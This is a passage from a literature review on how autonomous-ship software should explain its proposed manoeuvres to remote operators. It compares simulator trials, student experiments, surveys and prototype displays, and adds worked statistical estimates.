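The simulated ship was an 8-metre boat with a top speed of 34 knots, manoeuvrable enough to correct a poor decision in seconds. One officer pointed out that the choice of action matters more on a large ship, which responds slowly, so comparing paths may be more helpful there.

The trial could not measure reaction time, because the officers could pause and rewind the video. Jose and colleagues state that the task did not evaluate performance or quick reactions. The trial could not measure error detection either, because the planner worked from perfect tracks and the researchers planted no faulty manoeuvres. An officer who declined a manoeuvre was therefore expressing a preference. Since every encounter came with explanations, the trial also could not show whether explanations help officers judge manoeuvres better. The researchers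 leave that question open, and add that some of the enthusiasm may come from novelty.

Planting a few errors would not have been enough with only four officers. Suppose each had faced one wrong manoeuvre and caught it. If *m* is the chance that an officer misses such an error, the probability of all four catching it is (1 − *m*)⁴, which stays above 5% until *m* reaches about 53%. A perfect score would therefore be compatible with officers who miss half of such errors.

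### Comparing the four studies

| Study | Participants | What they saw | What they did | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues, bare route | Seven deck-officer students | A proposed route | Followed it or steered themselves | Ratings and interviews |
| van de Merwe and colleagues | 34 navigators | Four levels of transparency | Interpreted the system's output | Awareness, workload and time |
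| Madsen and colleagues, added layers | Nautical students and licensed navigators | Labels, diagrams and simulations | Handled simulator encounters | Awareness and satisfaction |
| Jose and colleagues | Four experienced officers | Two alternatives with one-line reasons | Accepted or declined a manoeuvre | Decisions, ratings and comments |

The students shown only the route were in a fairly similar position to a remote operator. They came to each ship without prior context, had a deadline, and received poor advice half the time. The officers in Jose's trial were far more experienced but had no deadline and received no poor advice. Van de Merwe and colleagues timed how long their navigators took to understand the system, not how long they took to overrule it.

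The students stood on a simulated bridge with a wider view than some remote operators will have. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulator comparison at UiT, the Arctic University of Norway, in which adding a camera with a limited field of view to the radar data led the operator to manoeuvre more cautiously, slowing down before a sharp turn. The operator said that a full view from the bridge would have made it possible to assess the situation earlier and better. If the view of the traffic can change the manoeuvre this much, results from a full bridge may not carry over to a console with two camera feeds, whatever explanation the system gives.

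The best-supported finding across the studies is that showing the system's reasons helps more in complex traffic. Students who could understand a route shown without reasons when there was one ship struggled when there were two. Transparency offset the effect of complexity on the navigators' understanding, and the officers' comments also support the finding. The agreement is more convincing than any single result because different groups did different tasks.

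A designer could let the software decide how much of its reasoning to show. Zhang and colleagues propose a framework in which an "explanation manager" chooses among an overview, the rationale, the uncertainty, alternative actions and a special explanation for emergency takeovers. It would take account of traffic density, visibility, data link quality and signs of the operator's state, such as slow responses. The framework is still only a proposal. An operator who is slow and busy in dense traffic needs the reasoning most but has the least time for it. The framework would have to rank the need for explanation against the need for speed, and the navigator studies do not establish how.

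Jose and colleagues lean towards giving explanations on demand. The software then doesn't have to guess what operators need, but operators have to notice when they need more explanation, as the students did with the two-ship route.

This evidence largely leaves out vessels that the system fails to detect. Zhang and colleagues distinguish five ways an event can unfold in remote operation. The system may detect the problem and have its solution approved, detect it and have the solution rejected, or detect it and propose nothing. In the other two cases, only the operator notices the problem, or neither the operator nor the system does. The bare-route trial and Jose's trial both concern approval and rejection, since in each the system had already detected something to avoid. An operator who has to spot a fishing boat the system has missed is doing a different job, and an explanation of the system's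 reasoning might distract from it.

No published trial appears to have compared a short reason with a trade-off explanation of the same manoeuvre in a remote operation centre. In 2026, Jose and colleagues still listed as future work tests against other kinds of explanation in realistic simulators or remote centres. Zhang and colleagues cite a complaint that most guidelines on trust and transparency are based on subjective experience, which they call "unvalidated guidance".

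Such a trial would have to be larger than any of these four. Suppose navigators catch 60% of wrong manoeuvres with one format and 80% with the other. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong manoeuvres that researchers need per format is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 79

If each navigator uses one format and sees four wrong manoeuvres among a larger number of right ones, the experiment needs about 40 navigators. But some people are more vigilant than others, so four answers from one person carry less information than four answers from four people. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers, the number needed rises by a factor of 1.6, to about 64. Having everyone use both formats would reduce the number, but what people learn from the long explanations might change how they read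 the short ones.

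## Experiments with lay participants, engine monitoring and other remote vehicles

Researchers can recruit dozens of students far more easily than dozens of navigators. Several teams have given students advice that was sometimes wrong, so they could count how many bad proposals the students caught, which was not possible in the trials with navigators. But these experiments are a poorer guide to how a trained operator would behave.

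### Bad advice in a simplified collision task

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, ran two online experiments with psychology students, 72 in the first and 56 in the second. Each student steered a ship on a simple map that showed one other ship. Sixteen seconds into each scenario, a software aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The student then had eight seconds to pause the scenario and choose. Any turn had to be 15 or 30 degrees. Of the 40 scenarios, 32 needed a turn.

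The aid added up penalties, like the planner in Jose and colleagues' trial. It gave each direction up to one point each for a close pass, delay and breaking the collision rules, then recommended the direction with the lower total. In the first experiment, the explanation came in the instructions, before the task. Students learned that the aid considered those three factors, but not how it combined them. The aid was right on 28 of the 32 turns. Students barely distinguished its good recommendations from its bad ones, following 72% of the good and 68% of the bad.

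Pharmer and colleagues compare these figures with an earlier study in which the aid did not take the collision rules into account. Students in that study followed 85% of the bad advice. They were also reluctant to follow correct advice to turn left, which meant passing ahead of the other ship, against the rule they had learned. With the new aid, students accepted such advice 61% of the time, up from 48%. The researchers suggest that people accept an exception to a rule more readily when they know that the aid takes the rule into account.

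The comparison can't establish this because the aid changed along with the instructions, and the researchers did not assign students at random to the old and new versions. They also give two figures for left turns in the earlier study, 48% in the results and 63% in the introduction, and there was no increase relative to the 63%. Their conclusions about safety also conflict, since they first report that passing distances improved and later that the distances were equivalent.

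In the second experiment, which had a proper control group, all 56 students learned which factors the aid considered, and half also saw its confidence in each recommendation, shown as a percentage beside it. This time the aid was right on 24 of the 32 turns.

| Measure | Without confidence figures | With confidence figures |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice followed | 74.5% | 76.2% |
| Bad advice followed | 51.3% | 60.6% |
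| Average passing distance when the advice was good | 47.8 pixels | 50.0 pixels |
| Trust in the aid, out of 10 | 8.1 | 7.2 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The largest is that students who saw the percentages followed more bad advice. That estimate is rough because each student received only eight bad recommendations. Judging by the standard errors, seeing the percentages could reduce the share of bad advice followed by as much as 8 percentage points or increase it by as much as 26.

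The percentages may be part of the problem. On the 12 hardest turns they ranged from 65% to 69%, and the aid was right on seven, or 58%. On the nine easiest they ranged from 75% to 80%, and the aid was always right. Students had little reason to read 67% as little better than chance and 78% as certain. They still followed the advice less often on the hardest turns (64%) than on the easiest (81%), probably because they learned where the aid went wrong from the score they got after every scenario. Remote operators get no such score, because nobody finds out how a rejected manoeuvre would have ended.

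A confidence percentage also doesn't give a reason or an alternative. The result is therefore evidence against one kind of extra detail, but it leaves trade-off explanations untested. Pharmer and colleagues suggest trying a simple comparison of the passing distances for different manoeuvres, which would be the core of a trade-off explanation.

Passing distance was a confusing measure of performance. When the advice was bad, students who followed it passed the other ship at an average of 56 to 58 pixels, while those who rejected it passed much closer, at about 21. The researchers had scored each turn on distance, delay and rules together, so "bad" advice was not necessarily dangerous, and students who rejected it were not necessarily preventing a collision.

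For ships, the most useful result may be that the students preferred advice that matched the rule. In the second experiment, they followed 82% of recommendations to turn right and 70% of those to turn left. Officers know the rules far better and would probably be even more suspicious of an exception, so an unusual manoeuvre needs a stated reason more than a routine one does. The other results transfer less well, because the students had eight seconds, one ship to avoid and only a score to lose, whereas a ship's operator usually has minutes, several ships to avoid and a real vessel at stake.

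### Reasons that help people agree

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, showed 131 other students much more of an aid's reasoning. The students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, and the aid, which was right 75% of the time, recommended one. The vehicles differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them, and the importance of each criterion changed from mission to mission.

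The basic display showed how important each criterion was. The fuller one added the conditions the aid had taken into account, such as rain on the route, and how much they changed each vehicle's scores. That comes close to a trade-off explanation, since it compares two options on three weighted criteria. With the fuller display, students decided more accurately and faster, and reported less workload. Labelling the aid "somewhat" or "highly" confident had no overall effect, much like the percentages in Pharmer's task. When the label was "somewhat", students rejected more bad advice but also more good advice.

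*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments with this kind of task. With the fuller display, people accepted more good advice, decided faster and trusted the aid more. They were better overall at telling good advice from bad, but they also became more inclined to agree with the aid and did not reject significantly more of the bad advice.

In the two newest of these experiments, participants could detect the aid's errors from the fuller display. If the aid had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the map showed a rain symbol but the aid's calculation didn't include it. An operator would face the same kind of task when comparing a camera picture with an explanation that leaves out a fishing boat. The case for showing more reasoning depends on people making that comparison, but these students seem to have used the reasoning mostly to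 confirm good advice.

Consistent with this reading, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation. They had predicted a greater benefit without one. But the pattern is not universal. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review by van de Merwe and colleagues, includes an earlier experiment in which people accepted more good proposals and rejected more bad ones as transparency increased.

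In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice. Showing more of the reasoning behind the advice improved accuracy but did not offset the effect of the shorter time limit.

The faster decisions in the pooled experiments seem to contradict van de Merwe's trial, in which navigators took longer when the display included the reasoning. The students probably decided faster because the fuller display gave them figures they would otherwise have had to calculate. A comparison of delays and passing distances could save a remote operator time in the same way, but a sentence repeating what the chart already shows would only add reading.

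Choosing a vehicle resembles reviewing a route more than handling an encounter at sea, because there are two fixed options and no moving traffic. The students also received agreed weights for every mission, which remote operators don't have.

### Detail behind a click

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues also tested explanations on demand, which Jose and colleagues favour. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants could open the fuller display on any mission. They opened it on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, and their decisions were no more accurate than when either display was fixed. About one student in six never opened it in the first experiment, and almost one in four never did in the second. In the first experiment, students opened it more often for missions they had rated difficult, but not for those where a mistake would cost them more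 of their bonus.

Having the choice also raised students' reported workload in the first experiment. A similar design did more harm in an engine-room experiment. In *Advancing maritime technology* (2024), 16 marine engineers, with an average of about four years at sea, monitored a simulated engine room as they might from a shore centre. They had to name abnormal readings during scenarios that lasted nine and a half minutes. Each scenario had two faults, such as a leaking air cooler or a worn cooling-water pump, and each fault lasted two minutes.

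One display showed only the readings rated important in earlier research, with the rest available at a click. The other display showed every reading at once. Each fault changed at least one reading that both displays showed by default, so nobody had to click to detect it.

In the two easier scenarios, the researchers found no significant difference between the displays in awareness, speed or detection. They take this as a promising sign that a few critical cues can be enough. But a test with 16 people is weak evidence that the displays are equally good, and the engineers generally detected more faults with everything on screen. In the two harder scenarios, engineers using the click-to-open display understood the state of the engine less well, found monitoring more demanding, and detected both faults more slowly and less often.

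Most engineers clicked continually, although the researchers had expected them to click only when the main readings left them unsure. Their attention stayed around the mouse pointer. All the engineers looked at the affected readings at least once during a fault, but they often failed to notice that the values had changed, which psychologists call change blindness. Nine engineers described the amount of information as adequate and only one reported overload, so the amount was not the main problem.

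The participants were professionals doing a job that remote centres will need, so the warning should be taken seriously. However, they took part over a video call and watched for faults, whereas an operator approving a turn judges one proposal. An explanation of a manoeuvre would also have less to click on than an engine display with dozens of readings. The danger is greater when an operator has several ships, because someone who opens a comparison for one may miss a change on another. IMO's design for alerts, which shows the cause on request, carries the same risk. A designer could reduce it by making changes stand out, as the engine-room researchers recommend and as van der Kleij and colleagues did with arrows.

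### Two short reasons or one long one

The first message matters more if operators may not open the second layer, or may lose track of the traffic when they do. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, studied how many reasons a message should give and how much detail each reason needs. The 21 participants all worked with software for autonomous underwater vehicles, as operators, developers or engineers. Each watched three videos in which an operator typed questions about a vehicle's behaviour, such as why it was spiralling up, and then rated the answers on a seven-point scale. Seven people saw each version of the answers.

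| Version | Words of explanation in a sample answer | Understanding of what the vehicle was doing | Understanding of how it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two detailed reasons | 30 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| One detailed reason | 20 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Two terse reasons | 16 | 6.1 | 5.6 |

In the sample answer, the terse reasons were that the vehicle was fixing its position by GPS or moving to a safe depth. The detailed version of the first reason added where the fix was happening and that it would improve the survey data, which made it longer than two terse reasons. Participants rated their understanding highest with the two terse reasons, so an extra reason seems to have helped, while extra detail did not. These specialists presumably already knew why a vehicle needs a GPS fix, just as a navigator knows why a ship gives way. The 13-word message about the shoal and the ferry has a similar form.

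The experiment did not test messages with a single terse reason, the version closest to a go/no-go justification, because the researchers thought they would omit too much to be useful. The results therefore don't show that such messages are worse. The two reasons in the experiment were also rival possibilities, whereas the shoal and the ferry both applied at once. Data from underwater vehicles arrives slowly and unreliably, so the software listed what might be happening until it had better evidence. A ship's software could likewise list both possibilities when it cannot tell whether a radar echo is a boat or a wave.

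This early result is a useful lead, and the participants' expertise makes it more relevant to remote operators than most studies of lay people. But the participants rated their own understanding of videos and never had to approve or override anything, and the vehicle had no traffic to avoid. The analysis also appears to treat each person's ratings of the three videos as independent, which would overstate its certainty. The explanations came from a model that the researchers built by asking an expert to talk through recorded missions, so the explanations may not have matched the software's actual reasons.

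### Mission history with and without a cause

Three of the same researchers at Heriot-Watt University, Robb, Liu and Hastie, later tested explanations of failures in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2023). They analysed 238 sets of responses from lay people online, who watched videos of a simulated inspection robot failing to finish its job. After each video, participants chose what had gone wrong from a list, read the robot's explanation and chose again. The table compares four kinds of explanation with a control message that only repeated the robot's goal.

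| Content of the explanation | Words in the low-battery example | Correct identification of the fault | Confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed action | 11 | No improvement | Little change |
| Failed action and cause | 21 | Improved | Rose |
| Failed action and history | 32 | No improvement | Rose |
| Failed action, history and cause | 45 | Improved | Rose |

Mission history helped only when the message also gave the cause of the failure. The 32-word message, which said that the robot had set off, slowed down and stopped, made people more confident in their answers but not more accurate. The 45-word message, which gave both the history and the cause, produced the highest trust, significantly higher than the control message or the message that gave only the failed action.

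This matters when an operator takes over after a ship has slowed down to gain time. A hypothetical message such as "slowed to 6 knots at 14:10, holding course" describes what the ship did but not why, and could leave the operator confident but wrong about the problem. Adding the cause, "radar lost the ferry", would give the operator something to look for.

The researchers wrote every explanation to match the fault, so all of them were true. A ship's software cannot guarantee true explanations, and higher trust in a false one would be harmful. The robot had already failed, so participants had nothing to override and no approaching traffic to limit their time. Robb and colleagues add that expert operators might find the longer messages too wordy.

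### Whether trust or understanding leads to better overriding

Road-vehicle researchers have measured trust and understanding more often than ship researchers have. In *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf (2025) reviewed 25 road-vehicle studies for lessons about autonomous ships. Of the 14 studies that measured trust, five found that explanations significantly increased it, two found an increase that depended on timing or perceived risk, and seven found no significant effect. Explanations increased understanding in all six studies that measured it.

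Neither trust nor understanding shows that people override the system at the right moments, and one can rise without the other. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues with 40 people, explaining why a car had asked the driver to take over improved understanding but did not change trust.

Trust is an especially poor substitute for correct reliance. In Pharmer's second experiment, a student who trusted the aid completely and followed every recommendation would have made the right choice on 24 of the 32 turns (75%), but would have accepted all of the bad advice. Students without the confidence figures made the right choice less often, about 68% of the time, but rejected almost half of the bad advice. Stated trust also explained only about 20% of the variation in how often students followed the advice in the first experiment, and 35% to 45% in the second.

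Few of the road studies recorded behaviour. Petersen and colleagues used eye trackers with 38 people in a driving simulator and found that those who received explanations watched the road less and did better at a second task. An operator supervising three ships would benefit from the spare attention, but only while the ship they watch less is acting correctly.

Ranjan and colleagues recommend that autonomous ships explain an action and ask for approval before taking it. They expect this to increase trust and the sense of control, but a stronger sense of control is not evidence of better decisions. They also point out that seafarers have specialised training and work in teams, while road studies mostly involve a single driver from the general public. They add that drivers in these studies typically had 5 to 10 seconds to accept or reject an action, far less than most ships allow. People in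 simulators face no real danger, so their trust may differ from what they would feel on a road or in a remote centre.

Among the road studies, the one by Liu and colleagues, with 30 participants, comes closest to measuring correct overriding. Participants who were told about the car's limitations reacted faster and steered more safely when it failed to act. The explanation covered what the system might miss, rather than why it chose a particular manoeuvre. Ship operators could be given the same kind of explanation in training or at the start of a watch. An operator who knows that the sensors often miss small wooden boats has a reason to check the camera, regardless of the message about a turn.

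## What interviews, surveys and prototype displays show

Surveys and interviews include mariners, who are left out of experiments with students, and a few of the people surveyed or interviewed already operate uncrewed vessels. These studies record what people want and believe, but they do not measure whether an explanation leads to better decisions. Designers have also sketched or built displays for remote operators, but usually very few operators were available to try them.

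### Importance scores in a survey of seafarers

In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, researchers in Antwerp asked seafarers and nautical students about explanations. Between December 2025 and mid-April 2026, 166 people opened the online survey and 66 completed it, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Of the 62 who reported their experience at sea, 31 had more than six years.

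Each respondent played a master whose officer had called late about an unclear close-quarters situation. They looked at still images of the chart and the traffic, and wrote down what they noticed and what they would do. They then saw the same images with the assistant's decision and its importance scores for speed and rudder. The first encounter had a clear answer under the COLREGs, but the second was ambiguous, with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by.

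Trust was almost the same after both encounters (p = 0.936). Respondents tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but they were neutral about statements that praised it. Most disagreed that seeing the assistant had changed what they intended to do (median 2 on a five-point scale).

The assistant's decisions were always correct and the respondents' own answers mostly matched the expected ones, so they usually had no reason to change their answers. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that seafarers ignore explanations. To test whether the scores change minds for better or worse, the researchers would have needed to include some wrong advice or encounters that more people got wrong.

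The survey also had no control group rating an assistant that gave decisions without scores, so the scores' effect on the ratings is unknown. Everyone saw the clear encounter first, which may have led them to rate the assistant more favorably in the ambiguous one.

The explanation ratings are harder to interpret than the trust ratings. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer the questions on a scale, with 1 as the maximum. It was 0.91 and 0.94 for trust in the two encounters, but only 0.63 and 0.61 for explanations. For *k* questions with an average correlation of *r* between them, the standardised version is

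α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The eight explanation questions had an alpha of 0.63, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.18 between questions. The 11 trust questions had an alpha of 0.91, which corresponds to an average of about 0.48. A person's answer to one explanation question therefore predicts little about their answer to another, and the researchers found that the explanation questions measured at least three different things.

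One of the eight statements was "If my own view differed, I would override the assistant." The researchers reversed its scoring because the answers correlated negatively with the others, so respondents who were willing to override the assistant lowered its explanation score, even though that willingness is desirable in a supervisor. The answers to individual statements are more useful than the total score. Most respondents found the output easy to understand, but they differed much more over whether the explanation helped them understand the decision.

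In the comments, some respondents worried that junior officers would stop judging traffic for themselves. Others doubted that the assistant could handle a sequence of encounters. The two scores could not have reassured them, because both described a single moment and left out what the ship would do after its first turn.

Survey respondents who report little trust in automation may still rely on it. Zhang and colleagues describe simulator research in which 82.5% of cadets and 66.6% of experienced navigators reported only slight trust in automation. Many of them still kept trusting compromised systems in the first simulations, partly because instructors had set up the simulator and trainees rarely questioned the settings.

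### What mariners ask for unprompted

In a much larger Norwegian study, Aalberg and Kongsvik of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) sorted open-ended answers from 1,009 captains and mates about the safety of autonomous ships into 12 topics. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* lists the topics, which include reliability, human override, loss of skill, backup systems and ease of use. None is about knowing the system's reasons. The question was about safety in general, not explanations, so this shows only that reasons were not among seafarers' main concerns.

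One seafarer did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves above four metres unless it took the "bad weather route" that crews use. An explanation of trade-offs could therefore compare the ship's chosen route with that one. If it compared only distance and time, it would leave out the alternative this seafarer has in mind.

Another wanted several separate systems to do the same job and check whether they agree. This could catch errors that no explanation reveals. If a second detector with its own sensors picked up the fishing boat that the first had missed, the disagreement would alert the operator.

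People with experience of remote operation ask for something similar. For a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch (2025) interviewed 11 people, seven of whom had operated uncrewed vessels. Six of those seven had 180 to 600 hours of experience. Lynch asked all 11 to think through a coastal survey in which an uncrewed vessel sails back and forth in parallel lines, and to describe what information they would use.

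The interviewees talked mostly about the state of the vessel and its surroundings. Lynch cites 42 quotations in support of one recommendation, which is to show clearly the automation's current mode, the health of each system, the vessel's speed and heading, and whether any sensor has stopped delivering current data. The interviews also supported displaying the planned route and the order of tasks. Lynch concludes, like Veitch and Alsos, that operators should not need to know in detail how the automation works.

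Nearly all of this concerns transparency. Lynch suggests showing the collision rule and a reason for the manoeuvre, but that idea comes from Madsen and colleagues' research with students, not from the interviews. A vessel following planned survey lines probably makes few turns that puzzle its operators, so even though these operators didn't mention reasons, operators of a cargo ship in traffic might.

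One operator described a case where the forecast was for a swell of 0.1 metres, but the camera showed the boat rolling far more than such a small swell would cause. A system that planned from that forecast could have given a coherent reason for its speed, and the operator would have needed the camera to see that the forecast was wrong.

### A display for getting back into the situation

In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021), Porathe proposed a "quickly getting into the loop" display for operators who have been busy with another ship. The display is a window that opens when the ship's software raises an alarm. It should show the situation at a glance, along with the software's interpretation of it and planned actions, and offer simple ways to override the software. Porathe meant it for decisions about the next 1 to 10 minutes and would leave split-second decisions to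 the ship.

A timer shows how long the operator has to answer before the software takes a stated action on its own. In Porathe's example, a solid green line shows the planned turn to pass behind a ship crossing from starboard, with a certainty figure of 98. Dashed green lines show other manoeuvres that comply with the COLREGs, while yellow and red lines show ones that don't. The operator can click on a line to choose it.

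This shows the operator alternatives without adding text to read. But the colours show only whether each option is lawful, so an operator choosing between two green lines would still want the passing distances and delays. The 98 is also ambiguous, since it could measure confidence that the ship is there, that it is crossing, or that the turn is the best response.

*Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) describes the alarm screen in more detail. An orange border marks a warning that needs no manual action. One icon shows the other ship as it would look from the bridge, and another shows the weather, because different rules apply in restricted visibility. The suggested text is "Give-way vessel on port bow. Rule 17 applies. Keep course and speed."

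Those 12 words are a complete go/no-go justification, but such a short cue can hide a wrong premise. If the vessel on the port bow is a trawler with its nets out, and the software has mistaken it for an ordinary ship under power, keeping course and speed is wrong, because the COLREGs require a ship under power to keep clear of a vessel engaged in fishing. The text, the rule number and the icon would still match, because all three depend on the same mistake. Including "no fishing signals seen" would add only four words and give the operator something to check against the camera.

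Porathe acknowledges that if the software's diagnosis is wrong, the display fills with irrelevant information and the operator loses time. The display also never opens if the software fails to detect a problem.

The 2023 concept partly addresses this. It shows other ships' possible manoeuvres as dashed lines. When the operator hears by radio what a ship will do, they can click on that manoeuvre, and the software plans again with the corrected assumption. This would have suited the officers in Jose and colleagues' trial who wanted to call two approaching ships before deciding.

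Porathe also uses an emergency to show why an alarm should include what the automation will do next. In March 2019, the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost all propulsion in a storm off Norway after its diesel generators shut down automatically because of problems with lubricating oil. It came within about ten minutes of running aground. Earlier that day, the engine control room had acknowledged 18 low-oil alarms, each of which cleared within seconds. Porathe, working from an interim report and press coverage, presumes that the crew did not realise the warnings could end in a sudden shutdown.

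The alarms reported low oil but didn't warn that the engines would stop. A message such as "oil low, engines will stop" would have been nearly as short and much more useful. Porathe would also have given the crew the option to defer the shutdown. The crew would then have had to weigh the risk of damaging the engines by running them against the risk to the ship if they stopped.

If the data link fails, the remote centre has nothing new to display. Porathe suggests keeping an exact copy of the ship's decision software in the centre and feeding it the same data, so that it can keep simulating the ship's actions through a short outage. The operator would still see a plausible plan and the reasons for it. However, the copy would no longer receive data from the ship's sensors, so it and the ship may soon decide differently. The screen would need to show how long ago the link was lost, or the operator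 could mistake a simulated reason for the real one.

Because of the pandemic, Porathe developed the 2021 concept without consulting users. Zhang and colleagues list an expert walkthrough of a 2022 version, but nobody appears to have measured whether the display shortens a takeover or helps operators catch a wrong diagnosis.

### Showing the latest time to decide

Four experienced vessel traffic service operators have tried a related idea. These operators work on shore and give ships in busy waters information by radio, but do not steer them. *Evaluation of a Digital Assistant Concept for Vessel Traffic Service Operators* (Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues, 2025) built on a design approach that gives operators the latest valid time for a decision. During simulated traffic, the researchers manually triggered short text boxes about events such as a ship leaving its route or heading for shallow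 water. Some boxes only gave information, while others suggested an action or offered to carry it out.

The operators found the messages relevant and concise, and useful when time was short. But they did not always agree with the suggestions, and could not see what information the suggestions were based on. Several messages at once hindered their work. One operator was dealing with a ship dragging its anchor when a message appeared about an area they had not looked at for 20 minutes.

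The boxes also appeared on a separate screen, so operators had to look away from the traffic to read them. The operators suggested placing each message beside the ship it concerned. That would also let a remote operator check a reason with less searching.

Praetorius and colleagues did not test the deadline separately from the rest of the display. The deadline has an advantage that they do not discuss, which the crossing encounter from the start can illustrate. As the ship waits, the passing distance that each manoeuvre would give shrinks at its own rate. If a manoeuvre ordered now would give a passing distance of *d* miles, and each minute of delay reduces that distance by *k* miles, the latest time to order it and still pass at one mile is (*d* − 1) / *k* minutes from now.

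| Manoeuvre | Passing distance if ordered now | Loss per minute of waiting | Latest time for a one-mile pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to 8 knots | 1.44 miles | 0.055 miles | 8.0 minutes |
| Turn 30° to starboard | 1.81 miles | 0.073 miles | 11.1 minutes |
| Turn 60° to starboard | 3.21 miles | 0.141 miles | 15.7 minutes |

The figures assume that the ship turns and slows instantly, so real deadlines would be earlier. A single countdown of 11 minutes would be correct for the 30-degree turn, too late for slowing down and needlessly early for the larger turn. An operator who saw only that countdown might think no options remained when it ran out.

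A display that tracked each deadline could also shorten the explanation as time passed. After eight minutes, slowing down no longer meets the company's minimum, so the software could drop the comparison with that option, leaving the operator less to read as time ran short. The software could also hold back messages without a deadline, such as the reminder about the unwatched area, while the operator dealt with one that had a deadline.

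A countdown adds pressure, and an operator may approve a turn because the clock is nearly at zero. Any error in the tracks also carries over to the countdown. If the other ship speeds up, the operator may have less time than the display shows.

### Reasons before commands

Other designers worry about the opposite problem, that operators will act on a recommendation they do not understand. For a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries*, Yang (2026) designed a remote centre for Cstrider, an autonomous ferry project in Gothenburg. Yang held four interviews or discussions of about 45 minutes with maritime professionals, project members and design experts. One theme from these sessions was that automation must be explainable before it becomes actionable.

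An operator who sees a message such as "hold departure" also needs to know what triggered it, which ferry it affects, how urgent it is, and what will happen after accepting or rejecting it. Yang also wants buttons to describe their effect, so that an operator presses "Hold Departure" instead of "Confirm". With a vague label, an operator could understand the situation but not know what the click will do.

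The prototype spreads this over seven screens. A wide screen on the left shows the whole fleet on a map, and five smaller ones each follow one ferry. The operator can give detailed responses only on the main screen on the right, which shows the recommendation beside its reason, confidence level, known limitations and supporting camera and sensor views. For a ferry with poor positioning, it would also show the affected area, nearby traffic and the expected delay.

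Cases come in four levels. "Info" requires the operator only to know about an event, "Caution" to watch it, "Warning" to decide within a time window, and "Critical" to act immediately. Critical cases are an exception to Yang's principle because the operator may have to press the emergency stop before reading the reasons.

A more serious gap is that the software determines which events are routine. Yang puts routine events, including ordinary obstacle avoidance, in a log instead of the queue of cases, which spares the operator dozens of needless approvals. But if the software failed to detect a fishing boat and steered towards it, it would classify the turn as routine, and the panel with the reason, confidence and limitations would not open. The operator would have to notice the boat on one of the smaller screens.

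Two people from the Cstrider project reviewed the prototype and could follow its overall logic, but they found small text, unclear colours and time predictions that were hard to interpret. Some information did not match between the left and right screens. An operator who sees different priorities for the same event has to work out which screen is right before judging the recommendation. Yang presents the review as feedback on a design, not as evidence that the prototype improves awareness or safety.

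The reviewers preferred "strong" or "degraded" to a raw signal delay of 28 milliseconds. They were surely right about that number, because a ship at 12 knots moves only about 17 centimetres in that time. Replacing a passing distance with a word would be riskier. The company might define "safe" as more than one mile, which a master might consider too close in heavy weather. A display can turn technical readings into plain categories, but it should keep the numbers that operators have to judge for themselves.

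### Reasons on request

Porathe's 2021 paper includes a simple display from a control panel for a small ferry. The display lists the steps of the crossing with the time left for each, and the operator can open a step to see what it involves.

Operators seem to like being able to start exchanges themselves. Those in Praetorius and colleagues' study complained that the assistant always spoke first and that they could not send it questions. If operators could type or speak their questions, the system would also not have to choose a foil, because a question such as "why not slow down?" contains one. Zhang and colleagues report that a voice system improved novice navigators' awareness and decisions in a simulator, but that system guided them with prompts, so the result is better evidence for well-timed prompts than for explanations given only on request.

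The difficulty is that an operator handling two alarms may have no time to ask, and one misled by the short reason may see no need to. If operators open the longer explanation for a share *q* of wrong proposals, the share of those proposals that they catch is

*C* = *q* × *C*_long + (1 − *q*) × *C*_short

Suppose that operators catch 60% of wrong proposals with the short reason and 80% with the long one. If they open the long one 40% of the time, about as often as the students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments, they catch 68%, a gain of 8 percentage points out of a possible 20. This assumes that operators open the long reason no more often for wrong proposals than for right ones. They will do better if the short reason contains a clue that something is wrong, which is an argument for including a premise in it as well as a rule.

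The software could open the comparison automatically when two manoeuvres score almost equally. That would not help if the planner missed a vessel and scored the wrong turn far above the right one.

### Detail that adapts to the operator

If operators cannot be relied on to ask for explanations, the software could estimate how much explanation they need, as Zhang and colleagues propose. Their framework would use slow responses, signs of workload, past interventions and measures of trust. They also discuss brain and eye-tracking measurements. The traffic service operators asked for part of this, an assistant that considers their workload before interrupting.

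Lynch writes that operators who watch reliable automation for hours may instead have too little to do, and that adaptive systems could give them tasks to keep them engaged. The same software might therefore have to shorten explanations for busy operators and prompt bored ones to examine a route more closely.

Telling the two apart is difficult. A slow response could come from an operator who is overwhelmed, distracted or reading carefully. Even a fairly good detector would often be wrong, because overload is rare. Suppose that an operator is overloaded 5% of the time, and that the software recognises 80% of those moments but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. The share of its detections that are correct is

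0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 30%

In the other 70%, the display would remove detail from someone who had time to use it.

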